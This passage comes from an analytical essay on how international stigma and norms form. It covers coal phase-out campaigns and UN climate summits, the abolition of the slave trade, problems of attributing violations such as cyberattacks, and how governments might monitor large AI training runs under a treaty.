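Another norm is against public funding of fossil fuel projects abroad. Between 2018 and 2020, the G20 governments and the multilateral development banks provided an average of $63 billion a year for such projects. A loan, like a power station, is easy to date and attribute. In Glasgow, 39 countries and financial institutions promised to end this funding by the end of 2022, and the separate coal statement ruled out new government support for unabated coal power abroad. China had also decided to stop funding coal plants abroad, according to ZME Science's *More countries agree to quit coal at COP26*. The broader promise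 weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the G7 governments said they might invest in new fossil fuel projects abroad to replace Russian supplies.

The norm against new oil and gas licences is younger and weaker than the one against coal. Costa Rica and Denmark led the governments that launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance shortly before the Glasgow summit. Issuing a licence is a discrete act, but many producing countries depend on the revenue, and a new government can easily resume licensing.

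Colombian President Gustavo Petro stopped awarding exploration contracts, and in April 2026 his government hosted 57 countries in Santa Marta for a conference on moving away from fossil fuels. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August promising to revive exploration. Colombia then left the coalition it had helped to found, as Grattan reports in *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia*. Ireland and Tuvalu are taking over its leadership.

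In November, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced two huge new Turkish oilfields in his speech opening the UN climate summit in Antalya, according to allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart*. He probably did not expect drilling to disgrace him, since he chose to announce it to that audience.

### Who has joined the coal alliance

The Powering Past Coal Alliance began with 27 national and regional governments. Its *Who we are* page now lists 65 national governments, 52 regional and city governments, and 66 businesses, utilities and financial institutions. Most rich countries belong. But the national members together produce only 11 percent of the world's coal power, according to *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026). China and India, the two largest coal users, have not joined.

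Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance have cut their use of coal faster than other countries, on average. Joining may not be the cause, since members tended to have less coal and better-functioning governments when the alliance began. Jewell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the early plant closures members had pledged would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, roughly two months' emissions from the world's coal power stations. The saving is small largely because many of the members' plants were already old.

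Hoppe and Scheewel compare two members of the alliance. Germany joined in 2019, after a government commission had proposed closing the last coal plants by 2038. Membership did not speed up the phase-out, even though the alliance expects rich countries to finish by 2030. Morocco got more than 60 percent of its electricity from coal when it joined in 2023, and had no date for phasing it out. Two years later it committed to doing so by 2040, provided it gets enough international support. Experts credit the alliance with turning a general intention into a date.

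South Korea, which has the world's seventh-largest coal fleet, joined a global coalition to phase out coal power in November 2025. The government promised to build no new unabated plants and to close 40 units by 2040, but left the future of another 20 to public discussion (The Korea Herald's *Korea joins global coalition to phase out coal power*). The country finished its last planned coal plant that same year.

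The 2026 assessment still lists the United States as a member, although its government has ordered ageing coal plants to stay open. Breaking the norm therefore doesn't seem to carry much of a penalty.

### What the world has built and closed

Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026) reports that the number of countries proposing or building coal plants fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2025, which is good news for the campaign. But the world added 97.4 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, more than in any other year on record except 2015. (A gigawatt is about the capacity of one large power station.) So much capacity could be added while fewer countries were proposing or building plants because China and India now do most of the building.

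| Coal power, in gigawatts | China | India | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 78.1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Retired in 2025 | Just over 10 | Under 1 | 13 to 14 |
| Newly proposed, January–June 2026 | 69.3 | 9.7 | 10.6 |

The retirement figure for the rest of the world is calculated from the group's totals, and it means that the coal fleet outside China and India shrank slightly in 2025. These countries had 13 gigawatts under construction at the end of the year, a record low. That was 5 percent of the world total, down from a third in 2017.

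Owners are closing fewer old coal plants. About 70 percent of the units due to retire in 2025 stayed open. Hummer (2026), in *New data insights*, reports that only seven countries retired any coal units in the first half of 2026, and that the 4.9 gigawatts they closed was the lowest half-year total since data collection began in 2015.

The world's coal power capacity grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, but coal generation fell by 0.6 percent. It fell by 1.2 percent in China, where wind and solar met almost all the growth in electricity demand, and by 2.9 percent in India, where mild weather also helped. China justifies its new coal plants as a backup for wind and solar, and pays owners for having capacity available as well as for the electricity they sell.

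The number of new coal plants therefore moved in the opposite direction from the harm it was meant to track. A campaign that counted only new plants would have condemned China, whose coal plants ran less in 2025, and missed the United States, the only major economy to generate more electricity from coal that year. American orders to keep old plants open are much less conspicuous than a new power station. China's new plants still matter, because they could run for decades and their owners will want to use them.

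### Stigma or cheaper alternatives

Cheap gas and renewables probably account for much of the decline in coal projects, since many of the abandoned plants would have struggled to make money. The effects of price and stigma are hard to separate because solar power became cheap in the same decade that campaigners turned against coal. E3G, the think tank that hosts the coal alliance's staff, attributed the cancellation of 1,175 gigawatts of planned plants between 2015 and 2021 to a combination of markets, government policy and public opposition.

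China's experience suggests that cheap renewables alone don't stop the construction of coal plants. Developers there proposed a record amount of coal power in 2025, even though the country was adding wind and solar faster than ever, because the government supported coal. So politics must be part of the reason construction has declined where governments have withdrawn their support, and stigma may have contributed to those political decisions.

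In 2026, the war between the United States and Iran provided a rough test of whether cheap gas had been the main thing holding coal back. The war disrupted gas supplies and raised gas prices, which made coal more attractive and pushed its price up by nearly 20 percent in the first month. If cheap gas had been the main obstacle, companies should have started planning more coal plants. Outside China and India, they kept old plants open but proposed 10.6 gigawatts of new capacity in the first half of 2026, hardly more than the 10 gigawatts they had proposed a year earlier.

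One would expect this if stigma attaches more to building a plant, which is a single event, than to running one for another year. But one would also expect it on financial grounds. An old plant only has to earn more than it costs to run, whereas a new one must also repay its construction cost over decades, and a few months of high gas prices are a poor reason to take that risk. Solar and wind power also remained cheap throughout.

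There are some signs that governments care how coal looks when they host UN climate summits. Brazil hosted the 2025 summit and shelved its last proposed coal plants that year. Turkey had more than 70 proposals in 2015 and only one as it prepared to host the 2026 summit. In July 2026 even that project lost its environmental approval, though a company had begun planning another expansion the month before. Both governments gave up little, however. Global Energy Monitor notes that the Turkish project had stalled for years and few people expected it to go ahead.

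### The wording of UN climate decisions

Almost every country attends the annual UN climate summits, where decisions require consensus, as they do in the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats therefore argue at length over a few words, and the agreed wording gives some idea of how much criticism of fossil fuels all governments will accept.

In Glasgow in 2021, governments agreed to work towards a "phasedown" of unabated coal power. Reporters blamed India and China for weakening this from "phase-out". Even so, it was the first UN climate decision with an explicit goal of using less coal power. In Dubai in 2023, governments went further and called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which included oil and gas, but they set no binding timetable.

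In Belém, Brazil, in 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a road map for carrying out the Dubai decision. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Russia refused, according to an anonymous negotiator in Hindustan Times' *Negotiators in last-ditch bid for climate deal*. The final agreement asked countries only to take the Dubai decision into account, as Bardsley (2025) reports in *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment*. Brazil promised to produce a road map outside the formal talks.

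The argument resumed in Antalya in November 2026, without the United States, which had left the Paris Agreement in January. Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* reports that the Turkish and Australian organisers dropped the fossil fuel language from their draft on 19 November. The last version recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety" but never used the words "fossil fuels". It promoted carbon capture, which critics feared would become an excuse to keep producing fossil fuels.

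The European Union, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and several other countries rejected the COP31 text. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, said the EU would not endorse a decision "that does not even mention fossil fuels" (Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*). The summit ended more than 44 hours late and was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall agreement. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a different account, saying that Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

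The EU's position shows how a phrase can become a bright line when the activity it describes is continuous. Negotiators would find it hard to say how much coal is too much, but they can all see whether a text contains two particular words. The Dubai decision remains in force despite the setback in Antalya. India and Nigeria, which had opposed a road map in the official text, supported Brazil's voluntary one, according to allAfrica.

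The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. Slightly less than half of the countries taking part in Belém backed a road map, so they might have lost a vote as well.

### Who should stop first

Many developing countries object that the norm would burden them with solving a problem that rich countries did most to cause. *A diluted COP* (2025), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, explains that they don't want to share this burden equally, because cutting fossil fuels would slow their economic growth more.

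The norm against coal also suits some of the countries that promote it. Nazareth and colleagues observe that Britain and Canada, which founded the coal alliance, already had little coal power or were giving it up, while both produced large amounts of oil and gas. After Glasgow, the press criticised India and China over coal but paid much less attention to the lack of any promise on oil and gas, which would have required sacrifices from Norway, Canada or the United States. Countries criticised over coal can easily reply that some of those promoting the norm still produce oil and gas.

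Nazareth and colleagues would keep the norm against coal but combine it with others. Rich countries would cut oil and gas at the same time and help poorer ones pay for the change, preferably with grants, which would not add to their debts. The coal alliance already gives countries outside the OECD and EU until 2040 to phase out coal, ten years longer than the rest.

Supporters of the norm can also reply that the dispute isn't simply between rich and poor countries. The Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, which are especially vulnerable to rising seas, rejected the Antalya text as too weak, while Saudi Arabia was among the strongest opponents of naming fossil fuels. But they still have to answer the complaint about money. In Antalya, Ghana's environment minister, speaking for the African negotiators, said the draft had only "a single generic sentence" on a fair transition (Mail & Guardian's *COP31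 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). By 2022, rich countries had missed earlier targets for climate funding.

A fairer norm would be harder to enforce through stigma because it would be more complicated than "no new coal." If a country's deadline depended on its income, on what other countries did about oil, and on how much help it received, almost any government could claim that another had broken the bargain first.

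### The slave trade and slavery

Abolition is the most encouraging precedent, because slavery was pervasive, as fossil fuels are now. In the 1780s people all over Britain put slave-grown sugar in their tea, and merchants, banks and insurers profited from the system. The campaigners who formed a committee in London in 1787 decided to attack the slave trade first and leave slavery itself for later. Granville Sharp wanted to condemn both, but the other members thought Parliament would regulate shipping more readily than interfere with planters' property. They also hoped that planters who could no longer buy captives would treat the people they already held less brutally.

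The slave trade made a better target than slavery itself, for some of the same reasons that a new power station makes a good target. Slavery in the Caribbean was a daily routine an ocean away from Britain, but the trade consisted of separate voyages, and each ship had a name, an owner, a captain and a sailing date. Campaigners collected testimony from sailors and published a diagram of one ship, the *Brookes*, with captives packed side by side. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

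Slavery did not wither away as the campaigners had hoped. Parliament did not abolish it in most of the empire until 1833, after another mass campaign and a large slave rebellion in Jamaica. It compensated the owners with £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Stigmatizing the most visible part of a practice can therefore be a first step, but ending the rest takes further action.

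The comparison between fossil fuels and slavery fails in at least two ways. Enslaving someone wrongs that person even if nobody else does it, whereas burning a little coal does serious harm only because so many others burn it too. Opponents of slavery could also give up slave-grown sugar, as several hundred thousand Britons did in the early 1790s, while opponents of fossil fuels can rarely avoid using them altogether.

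Britain also had far more power over the slave trade than the coal alliance has over coal. It was one of the largest slave-trading countries when it banned the trade, and its navy then seized other countries' slave ships for decades. The alliance's members can't stop countries outside it, such as China, from using coal power stations.

The abolition of the British slave trade may also be clearer evidence of what moral pressure can do than the turn away from coal. Historians have long argued about whether the trade was in economic decline by 1807, but many now think it was still profitable. If so, Parliament gave up something valuable. Countries have turned against coal as the alternatives became cheaper, which makes it harder to tell how much the stigma achieved.

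A worldwide ban on new coal plants would eventually end coal power, even without a second campaign against existing plants, because coal plants wear out and their owners retire them at an average age of 37. The United States' ban on importing slaves from 1808 did not end slavery in this way. The enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mainly because the law also enslaved the children of enslaved women. But a coal plant that opened in 2025 and closed at age 37 would run until 2062, and Global Energy Monitor says that every coal plant must close by 2040 to limit warming to 1.5°C.

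## Seeing a violation, naming its author and reading its intent

Some wrongs are much easier than others to turn into an international scandal. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that the most successful international campaigns concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people or unequal treatment under the law. Stories of bodily harm were especially effective when a short, clear chain of causes linked the harm to someone responsible.

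The causal chain between a torturer and a prisoner is about as short as possible. Keck and Sikkink also compare the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which both lend to poor countries. Campaigners could persuade people that the Bank was responsible for the damage from projects it had paid for. They had more trouble blaming the Fund for food riots, because that chain was longer and ran through negotiations that neither the Fund nor the governments made public.

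Scholars have mostly studied successful campaigns, so the pattern might look different if they had studied failures as carefully. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, finds some merit in this complaint, though he credits Keck and Sikkink with having looked at failures too. He also gives an example of campaigners overcoming a government's attempt to hide its responsibility. A government that secretly seizes its opponents and denies holding them is trying to prevent anyone from naming a culprit. Amnesty International named this practice "disappearances" and treated it as a distinct kind of abuse, so that a denial could count as part of the abuse instead of ending the discussion.

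Campaigners seem to think similarly. E-International Relations' *Review* of a book by the political scientist Charli Carpenter lists an obviously vulnerable victim and an obviously guilty perpetrator among the features that help an issue get adopted. But *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), which reports on focus groups with campaigners and officials, found that they cared about relations between the groups in their network as well as the issue itself. The campaign against killer robots, for example, began without any known victims. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners chose weapons that, in her view, did not yet exist, when people said depleted uranium munitions were already harming thousands.

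### Seven cases compared

Keck and Sikkink's finding fits the argument that condemnation needs a visible event, a known author and a clear intent. The table applies these three conditions to the act campaigners condemned in each case, not to the technology as a whole.

| Condemned act | Can outsiders see it? | Can they name who did it? | Can they tell it was deliberate? | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
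| Using a nuclear weapon | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, barring an accident or unauthorized launch | Very strong |
| Using a chemical weapon | Usually | Often, but sometimes only after years | Yes for chlorine dropped on a town, less clearly for tear gas | Strong, though some governments defy it |
| Testing a nuclear weapon | Yes, unless the test is tiny or muffled | Usually, from its location | Yes for a large test | Strong |
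| Sterilizing someone by force | Usually, from medical records | Yes | Yes, often from a signed order | Strong, but decades late |
| Making a virus more dangerous | Rarely, unless the researchers publish | Yes, once they publish | Only with difficulty | Disputed |
| Letting a weapon choose a human target | The attack, but seldom the machine's part in it | Usually the army, but not who or what decided | Only with difficulty | Weak so far |
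| Building a coal power station | Yes, even from a satellite | Yes | Yes, though the owner wants electricity, not warming | Varies by country |

Sterilization and coal in the table meet the three conditions about as well as a nuclear strike does, but they attracted stigma late or only in some countries. Many governments regard a new coal plant as development, much as officials once saw forced sterilization as medicine. The conditions let people assign blame once they think an act is wrong, but they don't make people think it is wrong.

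Chemical weapons present the opposite problem, because the stigma is strong even though investigators sometimes need years to name an attacker. This may be because the taboo formed before attribution became difficult. Germany openly defended its use of gas in 1915, so nobody needed an investigation while the taboo was forming. Once it had formed, attackers had a reason to lie. A stigma can therefore make violations harder to trace. This may matter for superintelligence, since companies that now advertise their plans to build it would have a reason to stop advertising them if the plans became shameful.

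The row on viruses is a simplification, because outsiders rarely see a risky experiment, but everyone would notice a pandemic that resulted from one. After COVID-19, whose origin is still unknown, suspicion spread to a whole field of research. When people see a disaster but can't identify who, if anyone, caused it, they may stigmatize a category instead, including people who weren't responsible.

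### Telling uses apart, and how much an inspector learns

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why governments have managed to limit some weapons by treaty but not others. Unlike a treaty, a stigma doesn't need negotiators or signatures, but both depend on outsiders being able to tell forbidden from permitted activity. Nearly all technology has some civilian and military use, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains little. Vaynman and Volpe therefore rate each technology on two scales.

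Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on four things:

- physical features, such as a warship's armour and large guns
- how far military and civilian development follow the same path
- where and how people deploy the finished product
- how quickly an owner could convert one kind into the other

Integration is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and civilian economy. The more widely a country uses it, the more secrets an inspection exposes, because inspectors also see things they weren't sent to check. Someone checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones might also learn the weak points of other military drones, or steal the design of a commercial power system.

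Low distinguishability therefore makes inspections more necessary, and high integration makes them more dangerous to accept. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from torpedoes to satellites. Because some technologies changed in distinguishability or integration over time, Vaynman and Volpe had 29 cases to compare.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
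| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a treaty (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Treaties with limited inspections or none (16 cases, including warships and aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Treaties possible, but often only with close inspection (6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology) | A "dead zone" where treaties nearly always fail (5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones) |

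Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The United States wanted to inspect both space and military sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads, while missiles sat in underground silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

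The purpose of a satellite, by contrast, became harder to identify. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs that American intelligence could recognize, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Armed forces and businesses had also come to rely on satellites, so the United States feared what inspectors might learn. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

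Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, which made inspections tolerable. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants. But a visit to a reactor would reveal little about the country's tanks or aircraft, and it could reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

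The test of the theory has weaknesses. The researchers who proposed it did the rating themselves, with only two grades on each scale, and relations between the superpowers were changing at the same time as the technology. They have a fair answer about superpower relations in the satellite case, because the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979. The only treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious problems with verification.

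AI is not one of the 24 technologies in the test, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall in the dead zone, because little outside the code would distinguish a military system from a civilian one and because AI will have uses almost everywhere. Governments would need to inspect each other's systems but would be afraid to open their own to inspection. The appendix also rates some other technologies left out of the test, and it places semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone too. Vaynman and Volpe excluded such technologies partly because including them would have made the theory look better supported than it was. Governments had little reason to limit semiconductors, so the lack of a treaty doesn't show that inspection problems prevented one.

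### Judging behaviour instead of capability

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on managing behaviour instead of limiting what others can build. Outsiders then need to observe only the effects of an action, without inspecting laboratories. Diplomats did much the same in 1925 when they banned the use of gas but left chemical factories alone. However, governments can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a disabled satellite, but much less so if the first violation could be irreversible, as many people fear with superintelligence.

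Waiting for the harm makes a violation visible, but somebody still has to identify who committed it. Cyberattacks show how hard this can be. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not deliberately damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The rule covered behaviour, as the theory recommends, so nobody had to count or inspect cyber weapons.

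Two years later, malware called NotPetya spread from the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files, so the demand mainly made sabotage look like crime. American officials later put the damage at about $10 billion. Almost eight months after the attack, the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility, and the United States imposed sanctions over the attack.

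Attackers can also frame someone else. In February 2018 hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, using code that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The American and British governments did not publicly blame Russian military intelligence until October 2020. Even a correct accusation may persuade few people, because a government may withhold evidence that would reveal how it spies. The risk of revealing secrets also made satellite inspections difficult, but here the accuser bears that risk.

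Cyberattacks carry little stigma partly because attribution is slow, but also because they mostly damage data and machines rather than bodies, and because many of the governments that might condemn them carry out their own. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that had destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but neither has officially admitted it. Many people who could guess who was responsible also approved of the aim. Governments have since become faster at naming attackers, but the stigma hasn't obviously grown. In 2022 they took less than three months to blame Russia for disabling a satellite internet network on the day it invaded Ukraine, though by then the invasion had drawn far more condemnation than a cyberattack could add.

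### Looking for two bids among a thousand training runs

Anyone who wants to stop a bid for superintelligence before it does harm has to recognise it while it is in progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines the prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that rival states will sabotage each other's bids. Sabotage, like stigma, needs a target, and the essay gives four reasons why a government might choose the wrong target or miss a real bid.

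Outsiders can most easily track things like chips and data centres, but these are incomplete measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread across many companies and sites, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. Spying on a rival's progress also looks a lot like stealing its secrets, so it could raise tensions.

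The DeepSeek case counts less against stigma than against sabotage. The company released its model publicly, so nobody had to investigate who had made it. A saboteur has to know about a project before it succeeds, whereas people can condemn it afterwards. But condemnation that comes only afterwards is too late to stop the first company, though it can deter later ones.

AI Frontiers distinguishes two kinds of error. One is a false positive, where a government might see a rival stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that the rival is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The other is a false negative, such as missing a powerful new design. People who worry about missing a rival's bid to get ahead tend to demand a more sensitive test, but when such bids are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones.

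An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose companies and governments carry out 1,000 large training runs, of which two are bids for superintelligence. An intelligence agency has a detector that catches 95 percent of bids and wrongly flags only 5 percent of ordinary runs. On average, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
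| Ordinary runs | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| All runs | 51.8 | 948.2 | 1,000 |

The agency would flag about 52 runs, and only about 4 percent of them would be correctly flagged (1.9 ÷ 51.8). The detector, though good by most standards, does badly here because there are 499 ordinary runs for every bid, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than there are bids to find.

Publicly accusing all 52 developers would help the guilty ones, who could point to the fifty or so others who were wrongly accused. For most flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one ordinary run in 500. The agency could also test the flagged runs again. If the second test were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about four runs would stay flagged, and roughly 42 percent of those would be bids. Real tests would probably share some mistakes,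 because both would rely on much the same evidence about chips and electricity. Nobody knows the real error rates, and they would be hard to measure while experts disagree about what counts as a bid.

An atmospheric nuclear explosion is also rare, but it doesn't create this problem. Suppose two of 1,000 bright flashes in the sky are nuclear explosions and the rest are lightning or meteors. Lightning and meteors don't leave fresh radioactive debris, so a detector that samples the air would wrongly flag almost none of them, and nearly every alarm would be right.

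The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 from radioactive particles. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes how British and American weather aircraft collected them on paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion. Some senior officials in Washington did not accept that the American monopoly had ended until they saw further evidence. The essay predicts that superintelligence will have no equivalent of those filters, and suggests that people may recognise it only gradually, especially if it doesn't resemble their idea of intelligence. Many people would believe a rival's denial about an AI system, given that trained officials doubted an atomic bomb despite physical evidence.

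### What outsiders can learn from a data centre

Large data centres are at least easy to find. One with 100,000 advanced chips, each drawing about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, needs about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes. A company can't easily hide a building that size or the power lines that supply it. Outsiders can count such sites and usually find out who owns them, as researchers do with coal plants.

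Daley makes this case for monitoring large training runs, which he places between two examples from earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe. Missile silos are big, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of chips is as easy to spot as a silo, but what it is being used for is as unclear as with a fermenter.

This partly answers the prediction that AI belongs in the dead zone. That prediction concerns military and civilian AI systems, which may differ only in their code. Training a very large model leaves more evidence because it occupies so many chips at once. A rule about the size of training runs would therefore be easier to monitor than one about their purpose.

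Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to show how such monitoring might work. Each country would announce in advance any training run above a certain size. Developers and cloud companies would keep records that were hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare these with lists of chips and could ask for access if something didn't match. The agreement would aim to prevent surprises without capping anyone's progress. A government might value that if it expected to stay roughly level with its rival, but not if it hoped to win a lasting advantage.

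Under this arrangement nobody would have to read a developer's mind, because failing to announce a large run would itself be the violation. Three kinds of evasion would remain:

- A developer could build a secret cluster, which monitors would have to find.
- It could divide a run among several companies or countries, so that monitors would have to add up the pieces and decide who was responsible.
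- It could find more efficient methods and build a more capable system while staying below the limit, in which case there would be no violation to detect.

The monitors would also learn things they were not meant to know. To check the size of a run, they might ask how the chips connect, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computers, or how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Better AI would help spies as well as monitors, since a system that can find a hidden run in a mass of records can also extract secrets from records that looked harmless when a government handed them over.

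Daley fears that these difficulties would make one another worse. A government worried about spying would hand over less information, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which would make the first government more worried about spying. He proposes designing the monitoring to show whether a government is complying while revealing as little else as possible. Some chips might use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without disclosing what the work was. Researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system would withstand a determined government.

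Monitors also need to detect violations quickly. A country could copy a finished model to other computers, so monitors who discovered a forbidden training run a month after it ended could identify the culprit but do little else. Judging behaviour by its effects has the same limitation, except that here the finished model might not yet have harmed anyone. Critics would then have to persuade the public to condemn a company for making the model, without photographs of victims to support their case.

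Governments could start testing monitoring methods before they agree on any limits, as seismologists did for nuclear explosions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that were later used in the test ban's detection network. Daley doubts that AI monitoring can wait that long, and recommends short rounds of testing that researchers can revise as the technology changes.

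## How gradual change escapes condemnation

Even perfect monitoring would not lead to condemnation if each new AI model seemed acceptable beside the one before it. Gradual change can escape condemnation in at least three ways. Observers may judge each step against the last one instead of against a fixed standard. Organizations may decide that a warning sign is normal. People may also come to depend on a practice, which makes objecting harder even for those who still think it is wrong. Pointing out how much has changed might help in the first two cases, but it does little for people who already know and depend on the practice too much to object.

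### Comparing each step with the last

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) describes the best-known experiment on this. Seventy-six people, mostly students, approved or rejected estimates of the money in a pictured jar of pennies, which always held about $10. Participants earned more by approving higher estimates, but they had to sign a statement that each estimate they approved was within 10 percent of the truth, and they risked a $5 penalty if a random check proved them wrong. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for six rounds. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of these estimates, compared with 24 percent in the other group.

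In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rates were 43 percent among those who saw the gradual rise and 12 percent among the others. Participants then estimated the money themselves and were paid only for accurate answers. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. The gradual rise seemed to have shifted their beliefs, though their average guess was still well below $14.

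These results now deserve little weight. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for their data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study that did not confirm the original result. He no longer stands by the paper. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of its studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into her work (GBH News (2025), *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies any academic misconduct (Byrne (2025), *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). The blog whose concerns prompted the investigation had publicly questioned four other papers, not this one.

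Experiments on people's own dishonesty conflict on whether gradual steps encourage it. In the four studies in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to pay a severe bribe when the chance came at once than when they had first paid minor ones. Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds were 4.82 times higher in one study of 86 students. But the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities grew step by step. Neither result shows how observers judge someone else, which matters more for stigma.

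Better evidence comes from research on climate change. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the local lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures.

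In a follow-up with 398 people, 73 percent of those who saw a record of lake freezing thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, though neither kind of graph contained one. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that produced the same error. On a temperature graph, a few warm winters can look like ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so a run of ice-free winters looks as if the odds of freezing have changed. Results were similar in a further experiment with 247 people and real climate records. The final version of the research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

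Campaigners may therefore make a gradual process look more like an event by choosing a yes-or-no measure of it, as when they count coal plants. But the yes-or-no measure raised ratings by less than one point out of ten, and people who saw the temperature graph still thought the impact was considerable. The participants were also rating how serious a change was, with no one to blame for it.

### When wrongs become common

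Frequency can also change what people count as wrong. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Neither a warning that blue dots would become rarer nor a $10 bonus for the most consistent students prevented this.

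The same thing happened with ethical judgments. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments on people. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that supposedly relieves itching but causes it. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

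When blue dots instead went from rare to common, students called fewer borderline dots blue. If people judge conduct in the same way, they will object less to borderline cases of a practice as it spreads, but will keep condemning even mild forms of a rare one.

This may help explain why rare acts stay shocking, but it can't be the main reason. The students' judgments shifted for borderline dots, but they recognised a very blue dot however common blue dots were. A nuclear strike on a city is a clear case, like a very blue dot. The experiments fit the neutron bomb better, since critics opposed it partly because it might blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The experiments also don't show that gradual change has a special effect, because a sudden fall in the number of blue dots had the same effect as a slow one.

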